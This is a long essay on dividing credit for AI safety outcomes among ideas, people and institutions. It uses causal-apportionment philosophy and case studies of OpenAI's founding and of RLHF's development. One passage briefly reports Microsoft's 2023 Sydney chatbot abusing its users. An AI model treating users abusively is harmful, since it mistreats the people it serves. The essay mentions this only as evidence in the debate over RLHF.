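# Dividing credit for AI safety outcomes among ideas, people and institutions when causes interact

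## What it would take for each channel to have its own share

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its successes include companies adopting training methods that make their models less harmful and governments setting up institutes to test new models. People in the field ask what caused successes like these. Some credit the idea, some the people who pushed for it, and some the institution that adopted it and had the money or authority to carry it out. Often they also want a proportion, such as "mostly the idea" or "about half the institution".

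Whether it makes sense to give each cause a proportion of the credit depends on how the causes combined. A training method has no effect unless someone develops it, and a testing institute achieves little without tests to run. When causes need one another like this, it is unclear what total a share such as "half" would refer to.

### Ideas, people and institutions

Ideas, people and institutions are three channels, or kinds of cause that receive credit. Ideas include arguments, techniques and proposals, which others can take up from a paper or a conversation without the author present. The people channel covers what particular individuals did, such as the work they put in and the colleagues they persuaded. Institutions are organisations, laws and standing procedures, which continue when staff change.

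One person can belong to several channels. Paul Christiano led alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he also did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method belongs to the ideas channel, while his running of the team belongs to the people channel. He then founded a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and advised the US government's centre for AI standards. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company.

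This makes "What would have happened without Christiano?" ambiguous. In one reading, the technique is still published, but somebody else leads the team. In another, nobody develops the technique and the research centre never opens, which removes something from all three channels. Only the first reading comes close to separating people from ideas and institutions.

### The difference a cause makes

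People usually measure a cause by its counterfactual contribution, which is the outcome with the cause minus the outcome without it, allowing for what would have replaced it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes an agent's contribution as the value of the world minus its value without the agent, and gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so the counterfactual contribution of each is zero.

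The philosopher Robert Northcott defines the strength of a cause in nearly the same way. In Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, the formula is

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ the cause as it actually was, C₀ some stated alternative to it, and W the background conditions, which stay the same in both terms. The alternative need not be the plain absence of the cause. In sport, the effect of bringing on a substitute depends on which player comes off. To measure the effect of the sanctions on Iraq, a historian could compare them with milder sanctions, with no sanctions, with development aid or with military action, and would get a different number each time.

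Northcott thinks the numbers are objective despite this. A person's interests guide the choice of alternative, but once the effect, the alternative and the background are settled, the difference is a matter of fact, just as a car's speed relative to a given lorry is. Nobody may be able to find out what the difference is, because history allows no controlled experiments and the second term of the formula always refers to something that did not happen.

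### Bricks and mortar

Measuring a difference is not the same as dividing an outcome. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974), by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man lays all the bricks and his partner only mixes mortar for him, comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar would be absurd.

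Suppose that two bricklayers, Ann and Ben, lay 300 and 200 bricks in a day, and that neither gets in the other's way or makes up for the other's absence. If v is the number of bricks in the finished wall, then v(Ann) = 300, v(Ben) = 200 and v(Ann and Ben) = 500. Ann and Ben are additive causes, meaning that their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each would have alone. Without Ann, the wall would have 300 fewer bricks, which is also the number she would lay alone. Both ways of measuring her part therefore agree, and her part and Ben's add up to the whole wall.

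Now suppose Ann mixes the mortar and Ben lays 500 bricks in it, and there is no wall without mortar. Then v(Ann) = 0 and v(Ben) = 0, while v(Ann and Ben) is still 500. All 500 bricks are interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Removing either person loses all 500 bricks, so the two losses sum to 1,000, twice as many as the wall contains.

Even in the first case, the brick count gives each worker's share only if neither would have made up for the other's absence. If Ben would have stayed until dark to finish the wall alone, Ann still laid 300 bricks, but her counterfactual contribution to the finished wall is zero.

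### A table for three channels

A value function is a table that gives the outcome for every combination of causes present or absent. In the made-up example below, the outcome could be the percentage of new AI models that go through a certain safety test before release, with I standing for the idea of the test, P for the people who campaign for it and N for an institution able to run it.

| Channels present | Outcome |
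|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0 |
| P | 10 |
| N | 10 |
| I and P | 30 |
| I and N | 20 |
| P and N | 40 |
| I, P and N | 100 |

The idea achieves nothing on its own, since nobody acts on it. Campaigners without this idea get a little testing done, and so does an institution without campaigners. All three together get every model tested.

There are two obvious ways to measure each channel's importance from the table, which *Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect* (Maxwell and Sober, 2025) calls "zeroing-out" and "adding-in". Zeroing-out removes one cause at a time from what actually happened. Without the idea, the outcome falls from 100 to 40, a loss of 60; without the people, it falls to 20, a loss of 80; and without the institution, it falls to 30, a loss of 70. These losses sum to 210. Adding-in starts with none of the causes and introduces each by itself. The idea alone gives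 0, the people alone give 10 and the institution alone gives 10, for a sum of 20.

Neither sum equals 100, because the channels interact. Their separate effects account for 20 points. The idea and the people together produce 30 points, 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The corresponding gain is 10 points for the idea and the institution and 20 for the people and the institution, so the pairs add 50 points. The remaining 30 appear only when all three channels are present. Removing a channel eliminates every gain that depends on it, so the summed losses count the 50 points twice and the 30 points three times, giving 20 + 100 + 90 = 210. The adding-in sum omits all 80 points of interaction.

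The two readings also rank the channels differently. Both put the idea last, but people rank above institutions when each is removed (80 against 70) and tie with them when each is introduced alone (10 each). Maxwell and Sober prove theorems about when the two criteria agree and disagree.

### Three questions about a cause

Lewontin wrote that if the causes of an individual event interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to them. Northcott appears to say the reverse, that interaction is no special problem. In Northcott's example, mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together give a Nazi government a probability of 0.8, and any one of them alone would give it 0.05. The probability falls to 0.1 without the unemployment, to 0.2 without Hitler's charisma and to 0.3 without the anti-Semitism. The strength of each cause is the drop from 0.8 when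 it is removed, so the three strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Northcott accepts that they sum to more than the whole effect and argues that this is what interaction means.

The arithmetic is correct, but the absurdity Lewontin identified remains. Northcott describes the exercise as apportioning responsibility, but strengths that sum to 1.8 are not portions of a probability of 0.8. They measure how much difference each cause made given the others. Lewontin was asking how much of the result belonged to each cause, such as how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes. A third and simpler question is whether something was a cause at all. In the table for the safety test, all three channels were causes, including the idea, which would have achieved nothing alone. The differences they made were 60, 80 and 70. We cannot work out a channel's share of the credit from the fact that it was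 a cause or from the difference it made.

Philosophers disagree about whether one thing can be more of a cause than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that a particular event either was a cause of another or was not. They imagine a paper for which one co-author supplied the guiding idea but did hardly any work, another put in most of the hours on routine tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. They respond to the question of who contributed more by asking what quantity is being compared.

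Baron and colleagues argue that no method of combining ideas, hours and words into an overall ranking can meet all four of their conditions. The method must work for any pattern of rankings, follow the measures whenever they all agree, compare two causes without looking at a third, and never let one measure decide everything. Their argument uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining voters' preferences, with measures of contribution in place of voters. Because the theorem concerns rankings, a method that used the sizes of the contributions could avoid this result, but somebody would have to choose an exchange rate between hours of work and good ideas.

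Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees of causation can be useful without there being one correct measure of them. They review psychological experiments in which people's graded judgements follow the structure of the case. In a cooking contest where one high score is enough for a team to win, people rate a successful cook as less of a cause when two teammates also scored highly. These experiments are good evidence that people think about causes in degrees, but they do not establish a rule for dividing credit, and Illari and colleagues do not offer one. They agree with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

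### Well-defined and conventional splits

An apportionment rule turns causal facts into shares of credit. A split is well-defined if the facts determine each share once someone has stated the outcome and the alternatives. The split between Ann and Ben is well-defined in this sense, since Ann contributed 300 bricks and Ben contributed 200. An employer may still pay them equally, but that decision about wages doesn't change how many bricks each contributed.

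A conventional split also depends on a choice that the causal facts do not settle, such as a fairness rule or a way of grouping the causes. In the safety-test table, dividing the credit in proportion to the losses gives the idea 29 per cent, the people 38 and the institution 33. Dividing it in proportion to what each achieves alone gives the idea nothing and the other two half each. Equal shares give each channel a third, but if people and institutions are merged into a single channel called "implementation", the idea's share rises to a half. The Shapley value, which averages a cause's added effect over every order in which the causes could be introduced, is a more careful rule of the same kind. Each of these splits adds up to 100 per cent and is consistent with every entry in the table.

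A conventional split can still be reasonable. There may be excellent reasons to treat equal contributors equally, or to agree on a rule before the work begins. But those are reasons for adopting a rule, and studying the wall further would not show that the mortar-mixer built 50 per cent of it.

### What people want shares for

Funders, employers and prize committees want shares for different purposes, so one set of numbers may not serve them all. A funder choosing what to support needs to know what the next grant will change. Paying for the idea adds 60 points if the campaigners and the institution are already in place and nothing if neither is, and these figures don't need to sum to 100.

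Counterfactual contributions can mislead when several funders decide at once. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A project that needs both donations would produce 15 units of benefit, while two smaller projects, one for each donor, would produce 10 each. If both choose the joint project, each can truthfully claim a contribution of 15, but together they have produced 15 units when they could have produced 20. But if Bob has already committed his money to the joint project, Alice does best to join him.

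Rewards are different, because a fixed prize has to be divided completely. Paying each channel in the table for the difference it made would hand out 210 for an outcome worth 100. Judging a track record means estimating how somebody would do again, perhaps with weaker colleagues or a less willing institution, and the 80 points that the campaigners added with everything else in place are a poor guide to that. Baron and colleagues find that responsibility among their imagined co-authors also divides differently for different purposes. The others may owe the most gratitude to the one who had the idea, but the rewriting is probably her job because she did so little of the work.

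In 2020 the grant-making organisation Open Phil tried to measure such influences. It surveyed people who worked on, or were interested in, problems that affect the long-term future, and asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. Respondents first named up to four factors of any kind. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms on a scale that Open Phil converted into points, and picked the three that had helped them most. Open Phil also counted how often people mentioned each influence, which gave a fourth measure. Organisations' share of the credit was about 10 percentage points higher in the top-three picks than in the ratings or the open question, and the survey's analyst was not sure why.

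Open Phil recommended giving the four measures equal weight. When a respondent named a programme that two organisations ran jointly, Open Phil credited half to each. Both choices are sensible conventions. Open Phil had no similar solution for its own position in the rankings, and it advised readers mostly to ignore that result, partly because it could not tell how much respondents were crediting it for having funded other influences on the list.

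## The founding of OpenAI: causes that needed one another

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Arguments about the danger of AI, the efforts of a few people and the form of the new institution all contributed to its founding, and probably none of them could have produced the lab alone. A lawsuit between two of the founders later made much of their early correspondence public, so the evidence about the founding is unusually good.

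Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. He claimed that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a business. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It did not rule on the merits of his complaint, and it was not asked who deserved credit for the founding. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

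### What the founders brought together

In 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in and advises start-ups. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails from the court case and from OpenAI's own posts, contains this exchange and many later ones.

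Google owned DeepMind, a London lab that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said that OpenAI would not have existed if Google co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist", someone who prefers humans to digital life. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* describes this as the most animated part of his testimony.

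Google's lead was alarming only to someone who already thought that advanced AI would be enormously powerful or dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control, with catastrophic results. One reader commented on the email archive that Musk and Altman had both read the book and met Bostrom in 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning of the same danger for much longer, may also have influenced them. Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai". Musk explained his own reasons in an email of November 2015, listed among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the "biggest near-term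 existential threat", then "action should follow belief".

Musk also offered money. On 22 November he told Greg Brockman, who was organising the lab with Altman, that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. His promise mattered more than his money in December 2015, because little of the money can have paid for the launch. The earliest donation from Musk in The Verge's list is $500,000 in May 2016, and his money manager explained that Musk had not paid the first quarterly contribution because OpenAI had no legal entity ready to receive it.

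Altman and Brockman did most of the organising that the emails record. Altman proposed a governing board, approached other donors, and offered space and legal help from Y Combinator to the new lab. Brockman drafted the announcement and sent researchers job offers with a salary of $175,000.

They most wanted to recruit Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. He testified that he had turned down $6 million a year there to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). On 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone who had agreed to join. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word, and they announced OpenAI that afternoon.

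The nonprofit form was part of Altman's first proposal, but Musk wavered over it. On 20 November he wrote that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, but in another email that month he favoured an independent nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) later published the first email to show that he had questioned the structure from the beginning. The founders later used the nonprofit form in recruiting. In his draft of the announcement, Musk admitted that other employers paid more and hoped that the best researchers would care most about the goal and the structure.

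At the trial, Musk said that he had come up with the idea for OpenAI and its name, recruited the key people and provided all of the initial funding, as Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reported. The emails do not support his claim to the idea. Altman proposed the lab to Musk, who answered that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

### The short circuit and the house fire

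The philosopher J. L. Mackie developed a way to describe causes that depend on one another like this. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he imagines experts who conclude that an electrical short circuit caused a house fire. They cannot mean that the short circuit was necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also cannot mean that it was sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

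When people say a short circuit caused a fire, according to Mackie, they mean that it was one of a set of conditions that together guaranteed the fire. The others included flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. The set is minimally sufficient, because if any one condition had been missing, the rest would not have guaranteed the fire. The short circuit is therefore an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set, which Mackie abbreviated to "INUS condition".

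In Mackie's notation, A is the short circuit, X is the rest of its set, and Y covers every other minimal sufficient set, such as the oil stove together with whatever it needed to start a fire. The house catches fire if, and only if, the following is true:

AX or Y

A is an INUS condition when neither A nor X is sufficient alone and Y contains other sets of conditions that would be sufficient. People who say that A caused this particular fire usually also mean that A and X were both present and that no set in Y that leaves out A was complete.

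Here, calling A "necessary" means only that X would not have been enough without A. Some other condition, K, might have done the same job, in which case KX is also a sufficient set and belongs under Y. A historian can therefore have good evidence that somebody's work was necessary in this sense but no evidence about whether somebody else could have done it.

People can also make a causal claim without knowing everything in X or Y. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, a schema like Mackie's became the basis of a standard model of disease in epidemiology and has influenced definitions of causation in psychology and law.

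### The founding in Mackie's form

Suppose that the outcome to explain is the opening, in December 2015, of a well-funded AI lab independent of Google. The founding then looks like this:

(R & G & M & O & S & N & B) or Y

R stands for the arguments about AI risk, G for the fear of Google, M for Musk's pledge, O for Altman's and Brockman's organising, S for Sutskever's agreement to join and N for the choice of a nonprofit. B is everything else the lab needed, such as recent progress in machine learning. Y covers all other ways such a lab could have opened at that time, perhaps with a different donor or lead scientist.

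| Condition | What the evidence shows | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| R: arguments about AI risk | Musk gave the danger as his reason for acting, and Altman made safety a requirement | Whether either man needed Bostrom or Yudkowsky to reach that view |
| G: fear of Google | Altman gave it as a reason in his first email | Whether another motive would have replaced it |
| M: Musk's pledge | It raised the announced sum from $100 million to $1 billion | Whether a smaller lab would have opened without him |
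| O: organising | Altman proposed the lab, and Brockman sent the offers | Whether somebody else would have done this work |
| S: Sutskever | Musk checked for his answer on the day of the launch | Whether the others would have gone ahead after a refusal |
| N: nonprofit form | The founders used it to attract researchers | Whether anyone would have refused to join or fund a company |

The evidence is strongest that the lab needed someone to organise it. Whatever the founders' worries and Musk's promises, it would have had no staff unless somebody made the offers. A lab that could announce $1 billion clearly needed Musk's pledge. A smaller lab might not have needed it, because Brockman was already sending offers and drafting an announcement when Musk rejected the $100 million figure. But Musk had been involved for six months by then, and Altman had told him in June that his public support would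 help with recruiting. We do not know how many of the others would have joined without him.

Sutskever would at least have been hard to replace. In February 2016 Brockman named Ian Goodfellow and Alex Graves as the two top scientists in the field whom OpenAI did not have, and described Graves as loyal to DeepMind. This suggests that very few people could have taken Sutskever's place, though it does not establish that the lab would not have opened without him or one of them.

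The case that OpenAI's founding depended on the nonprofit form is weaker than the case for any of the other causes. Three weeks before the launch, Musk was prepared to consider a corporation. Sutskever told the court that OpenAI's mission was "larger than the structure", but he said this more than ten years later, when he held a stake in the company that he put at about $7 billion. Musk's later views were mixed. In December 2016 he wrote that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because it reduced the sense of urgency, but in July 2017 Brockman noted him saying that it had definitely been right early on. Both remarks are about how well the form worked, so they don't show whether the lab could have opened without it.

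The founders' case for a charity that would race Google to AGI used both the arguments about AI risk and the fear of Google, which makes the two causes hard to separate. Someone who thought AI was dangerous but trusted Google could have funded researchers at DeepMind instead. Without the belief that AI was especially dangerous, disliking Google's lead would have been only an ordinary business reason to compete.

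Fire investigators know from many other fires what short circuits do, and can rely on that knowledge in a house they have never seen. Historians have only one founding of OpenAI to study, so claims about what would have happened without Musk or Sutskever rest on what we know of the people involved and on rough comparisons with other start-ups.

### Why no shares follow

In Mackie's account, a condition either belongs to the sufficient set or does not, so if all six named conditions belong, they belong equally. If any of them had been missing and nothing had replaced it, the lab would not have opened. Each condition therefore made the whole difference to whether the lab opened, and the six contributions add up to six times the outcome.

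Giving each condition a sixth of the credit would not help, because equal shares depend on how we group the causes, as they did for the safety test. If we counted Musk's money and his public backing as two conditions, his share would rise from one sixth to two sevenths.

Credit could also depend on how many sufficient sets each condition appears in, so that a condition found in every set scores higher than one found in a single set. This would require a complete list of the sets, including those that never occurred. No such list exists for OpenAI, and any attempt to write one would be largely guesswork.

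Donations add up, so we can calculate each donor's share of them. In February 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. On that plan Musk's share was 57 per cent. OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024), which puts his share below a third. The two percentages cover different periods, and the first describes a plan while the second describes money received. Neither measures his share of the founding, because a pledge made before the lab existed could attract researchers and other donors in a way that the same sum given in 2018 could not.

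### Which cause becomes "the" cause

People nevertheless pick out one condition as the cause of OpenAI. Musk did so when he told the court about Page's insult. Mackie explains such choices using the idea of a causal field, which is the background that people take for granted when they ask what caused something.

One of his examples is a man with skin cancer who has been exposed to radiation. The facts about the man stay the same, but the cause we name depends on what we compare him with. If we ask why he developed cancer now and not earlier, the answer may be the radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the radiation cannot be the answer, and the cause may be something in his constitution.

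Questions about OpenAI vary in the same way. If we ask why Musk and Altman started a lab when other wealthy people in technology did not, the answer is what the two men believed about AI and about Google, since they all had money. If we ask why Musk and Altman started a lab when other people who feared AI wrote books and papers, the answer is their money and contacts, since they all had the fear. If we ask how a new lab hired people whom Google and Facebook would have paid far more, the likely answer is its mission and nonprofit form.

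In his story about Page, Musk names their quarrel as the cause of OpenAI's founding and treats his own wealth as background. Plenty of people must have had alarming conversations about AI in those years without being able to promise $1 billion afterwards. An admirer of Musk's generosity could, with equal justification, name the money as the cause and treat the quarrel as background.

Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a condition or as part of the field, as long as we don't treat it as both. But once somebody has stated the comparison, there are right and wrong answers, as there are with Northcott's choice of an alternative. For example, fear of AI can't be what distinguished Musk from Bostrom, because both men had it.

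### OpenAI, a rival or a race

The list of conditions also depends on how we describe the outcome. Mackie's experts were explaining why a fire broke out where it did and took the course it did. If they had asked why houses in that city burn down, the short circuit would hardly have mattered.

The narrowest description is OpenAI as it was, a nonprofit with that founding team and a stated mission to benefit humanity. On this description Sutskever and the nonprofit form were necessary, but only by definition, because a lab without them would not count as the same outcome. The risk arguments were probably necessary for a more interesting reason, since it is hard to see how a lab with that mission would have been founded if none of the founders had worried about AI. Mackie compares this kind of condition to the yellow fever virus, which is involved in every case of the disease but does not make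 everyone ill, since some people are immune.

The outcome can be described more broadly as DeepMind gaining a rival. Because Facebook already had an AI lab in 2015, Altman expected that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not donate to OpenAI. If Facebook's lab counts as a rival, the outcome occurred before OpenAI opened and required none of the six conditions. If a rival must be a lab founded to build AGI and keep it out of Google's hands, the founders' motives still matter, but Sutskever and the nonprofit form may not. In 2018 Musk told a friend that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and would try to create one through Tesla. He was evidently willing to use a for-profit company, although he reached that view after watching OpenAI for over two years.

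The broadest description of the outcome is that several companies ended up racing to build powerful AI. Given the potential profits, this would probably have happened eventually without any of the people in this story. OpenAI's founding could still have been necessary for a race by the early 2020s, even if a race would have started at some point in the century without it. We can't tell from the founders' emails how many years it brought the race forward, if any, because the emails are about what the founders hoped to do, not what everybody else would have done.

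### Did the AI safety community create OpenAI?

Some people who worry about AI risk believe their own community helped start the race they feared. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that ideas about AI alignment and the overlapping effective altruism and rationality movements played a "pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought this had considerably changed when advanced AI would arrive. Though very uncertain, they said they would feel better about a world without any of the three labs. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted them in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. He agreed that the influence was remarkable but viewed it more favourably.

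Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is the most direct evidence on this side, since Altman was there when the founders made the decision. But he wrote it more than seven years later, during a public disagreement. Yudkowsky regarded the launch of OpenAI as a disaster, and in the same post Altman credited him with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Smoking Robot interpreted the post as a retort. Musk's email about acting on his beliefs is better evidence, because he wrote it in the month before the launch and was not trying to win a dispute.

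Sceptics have two replies. The first is that influencing a founder is different from founding something. Musk read other people's arguments but decided for himself how to act on them, and many who accepted the same arguments would have advised him to do something else. This is a fair objection to the word "created", which suggests that the community acted through him, but the arguments could still have been a cause, because an INUS condition does not have to be part of anyone's plan.

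The other reply is that something similar would have happened anyway. In the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, one reader argues that OpenAI would not have launched without Musk's support, which he gave because he feared what Page would do with AGI. A second reader answers that the quarrel with Page was replaceable, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves and would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead. The first reader replies that history "turned on a knife edge". They disagree partly about Musk's character, but they are also explaining different things. The second reader's argument makes it likely that Musk would have started some AI project, but it gives much less reason to expect a nonprofit in 2015 that could persuade Sutskever to leave Google.

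Cowen raised the further difficulty that interest in funding AI safety cannot be separated from progress in AI, because few people would take the danger seriously without that progress. If so, the community's arguments could persuade somebody like Musk only after the technology had advanced, just as the lab depended on those arguments.

A speculative history written in 2025 imagines the world without any of this influence. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, no prominent researcher worries about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Investment grows more slowly at first. Large language models appear as a dull product of cloud-computing companies and spread through the back offices of other businesses. Around 2027, companies discover how much better the models become with more computing power. Because chips have improved by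 then, progress is faster than it was in reality, and hardly anyone is working on safety.

The author admits that the story is not evidence. It also removes far more than one condition from OpenAI's founding. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. A world without the risk arguments may therefore also have no DeepMind for Musk and Altman to fear. The story does give a reason to ask what would have taken OpenAI's place. If the slower start had given people more time to make AI safe, then the community's part in founding OpenAI did harm. If other companies would have caught up within a few years and paid less attention to safety, it may have done some good.

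## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a cause with a backup

Nobody can say what would have replaced OpenAI if it had never opened, but it is easier to identify who else could have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as OpenAI's researchers did in its early years. RLHF came out of safety research and later became part of ChatGPT, but other teams had the skills to develop it and a commercial reason to want it. The safety researchers may therefore have caused ChatGPT to behave as it did without making much difference to when the public got a chatbot like it.

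### From a backflip to ChatGPT

RLHF starts with a model that can already produce text. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, researchers train a second model, called the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

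Answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of the time. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People need to judge only a sample of the answers, because the reward model scores the rest.

Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that when he first wrote about the method in 2015, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements would be too expensive to train on. After he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing the method with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the results together that June. In their best-known demonstration, a simulated figure learned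 to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

Christiano also tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was more convinced that language models were the right place to test it. He built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and worked on the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it, which in early 2022 produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that was better at following instructions. A blog post, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, pointed out that an InstructGPT model performed as well as a model about a hundred times its size. ChatGPT followed in November.

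Two other labs had similar work by then. DeepMind reported in March 2022 that it had used RLHF to train GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company published research on reward models that December, and in April 2022 it described an assistant trained with RLHF. Google's chatbot LaMDA, from the same period, was not trained with RLHF.

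### Would somebody else have developed it?

Christiano published his account in January 2023 to answer critics in the AI safety community who argued that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF had so far had little effect on profits, and that the larger its effect became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway.

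Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it was not about to arrive from elsewhere. By his count a year and a half had passed between the two releases, and no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. (The gap was in fact nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

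Christiano was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". His main example was John Schulman, whose OpenAI team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued the work was harmful. He said teams in other organisations, with no close connection to Christiano, would be better evidence.

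Habryka's list left out DeepMind, which had trained GopherCite eight months before ChatGPT came out. But Irving worked on GopherCite, so DeepMind was not independent of OpenAI's team either. The two labs besides OpenAI known to have used RLHF on language models before ChatGPT's release both employed people who had worked with Christiano.

This is weaker evidence for Habryka than it seems, because OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, and after that nobody had a reason to invent it again. Newton and Leibniz could both invent calculus because neither had read the other's work. The rapid spread of RLHF after ChatGPT does not settle the dispute either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that all the labs were using RLHF or variants of it on their current models. This shows that they wanted the method, but by then they could copy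 it.

The backup could have been a different method. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered text-davinci-002, which it had trained to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used full RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between the two models was real but modest, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use. One reader had found text-davinci-002 much worse at conversation. Another noted that the models might also have differed in their earlier training, in which case comparing them could not isolate the effect of RLHF.

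In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which was soon abusing its users. Habryka took this as new evidence for his side. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that companies could not sell a chatbot without the method. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but LaMDA and text-davinci-002 did not have that problem, even though both were trained without RLHF.

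Christiano is probably right that somebody would have developed RLHF or a substitute for it. Companies that sell chatbots need them to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing the company, and several approaches that used human ratings were already working. The evidence is much weaker on how long it would have taken.

### Why a backup defeats the simple test

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) takes a standard example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin on his first mission shoots and kills the victim. If he had lost his nerve, a supervisor standing by would have shot the victim instead.

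Under the simple counterfactual test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the trainee had not fired, the supervisor would have, and the victim would still have died, so the test implies that the trainee's shot did not cause the death. It also rules out the supervisor, who did nothing, which means that nobody's action counts as a cause even though the victim was shot.

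The philosopher David Lewis offered a solution in *Causation* (1973). He proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. The bullet would not have been in the air if the trainee had not fired. Once it was in the air, the death depended on it. The supervisor had seen the trainee fire and stood down, so if the bullet had vanished halfway, the victim would have lived. (Lewis ruled out reasoning backwards from the missing bullet to the conclusion that the trainee never fired.) The shot is therefore a cause of the death, although the death does not depend on it directly.

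This solution works only if the backup drops out early enough. In another of Lewis's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's rock at any stage of its flight, so Lewis's chain has no last link. Philosophers call this late preemption.

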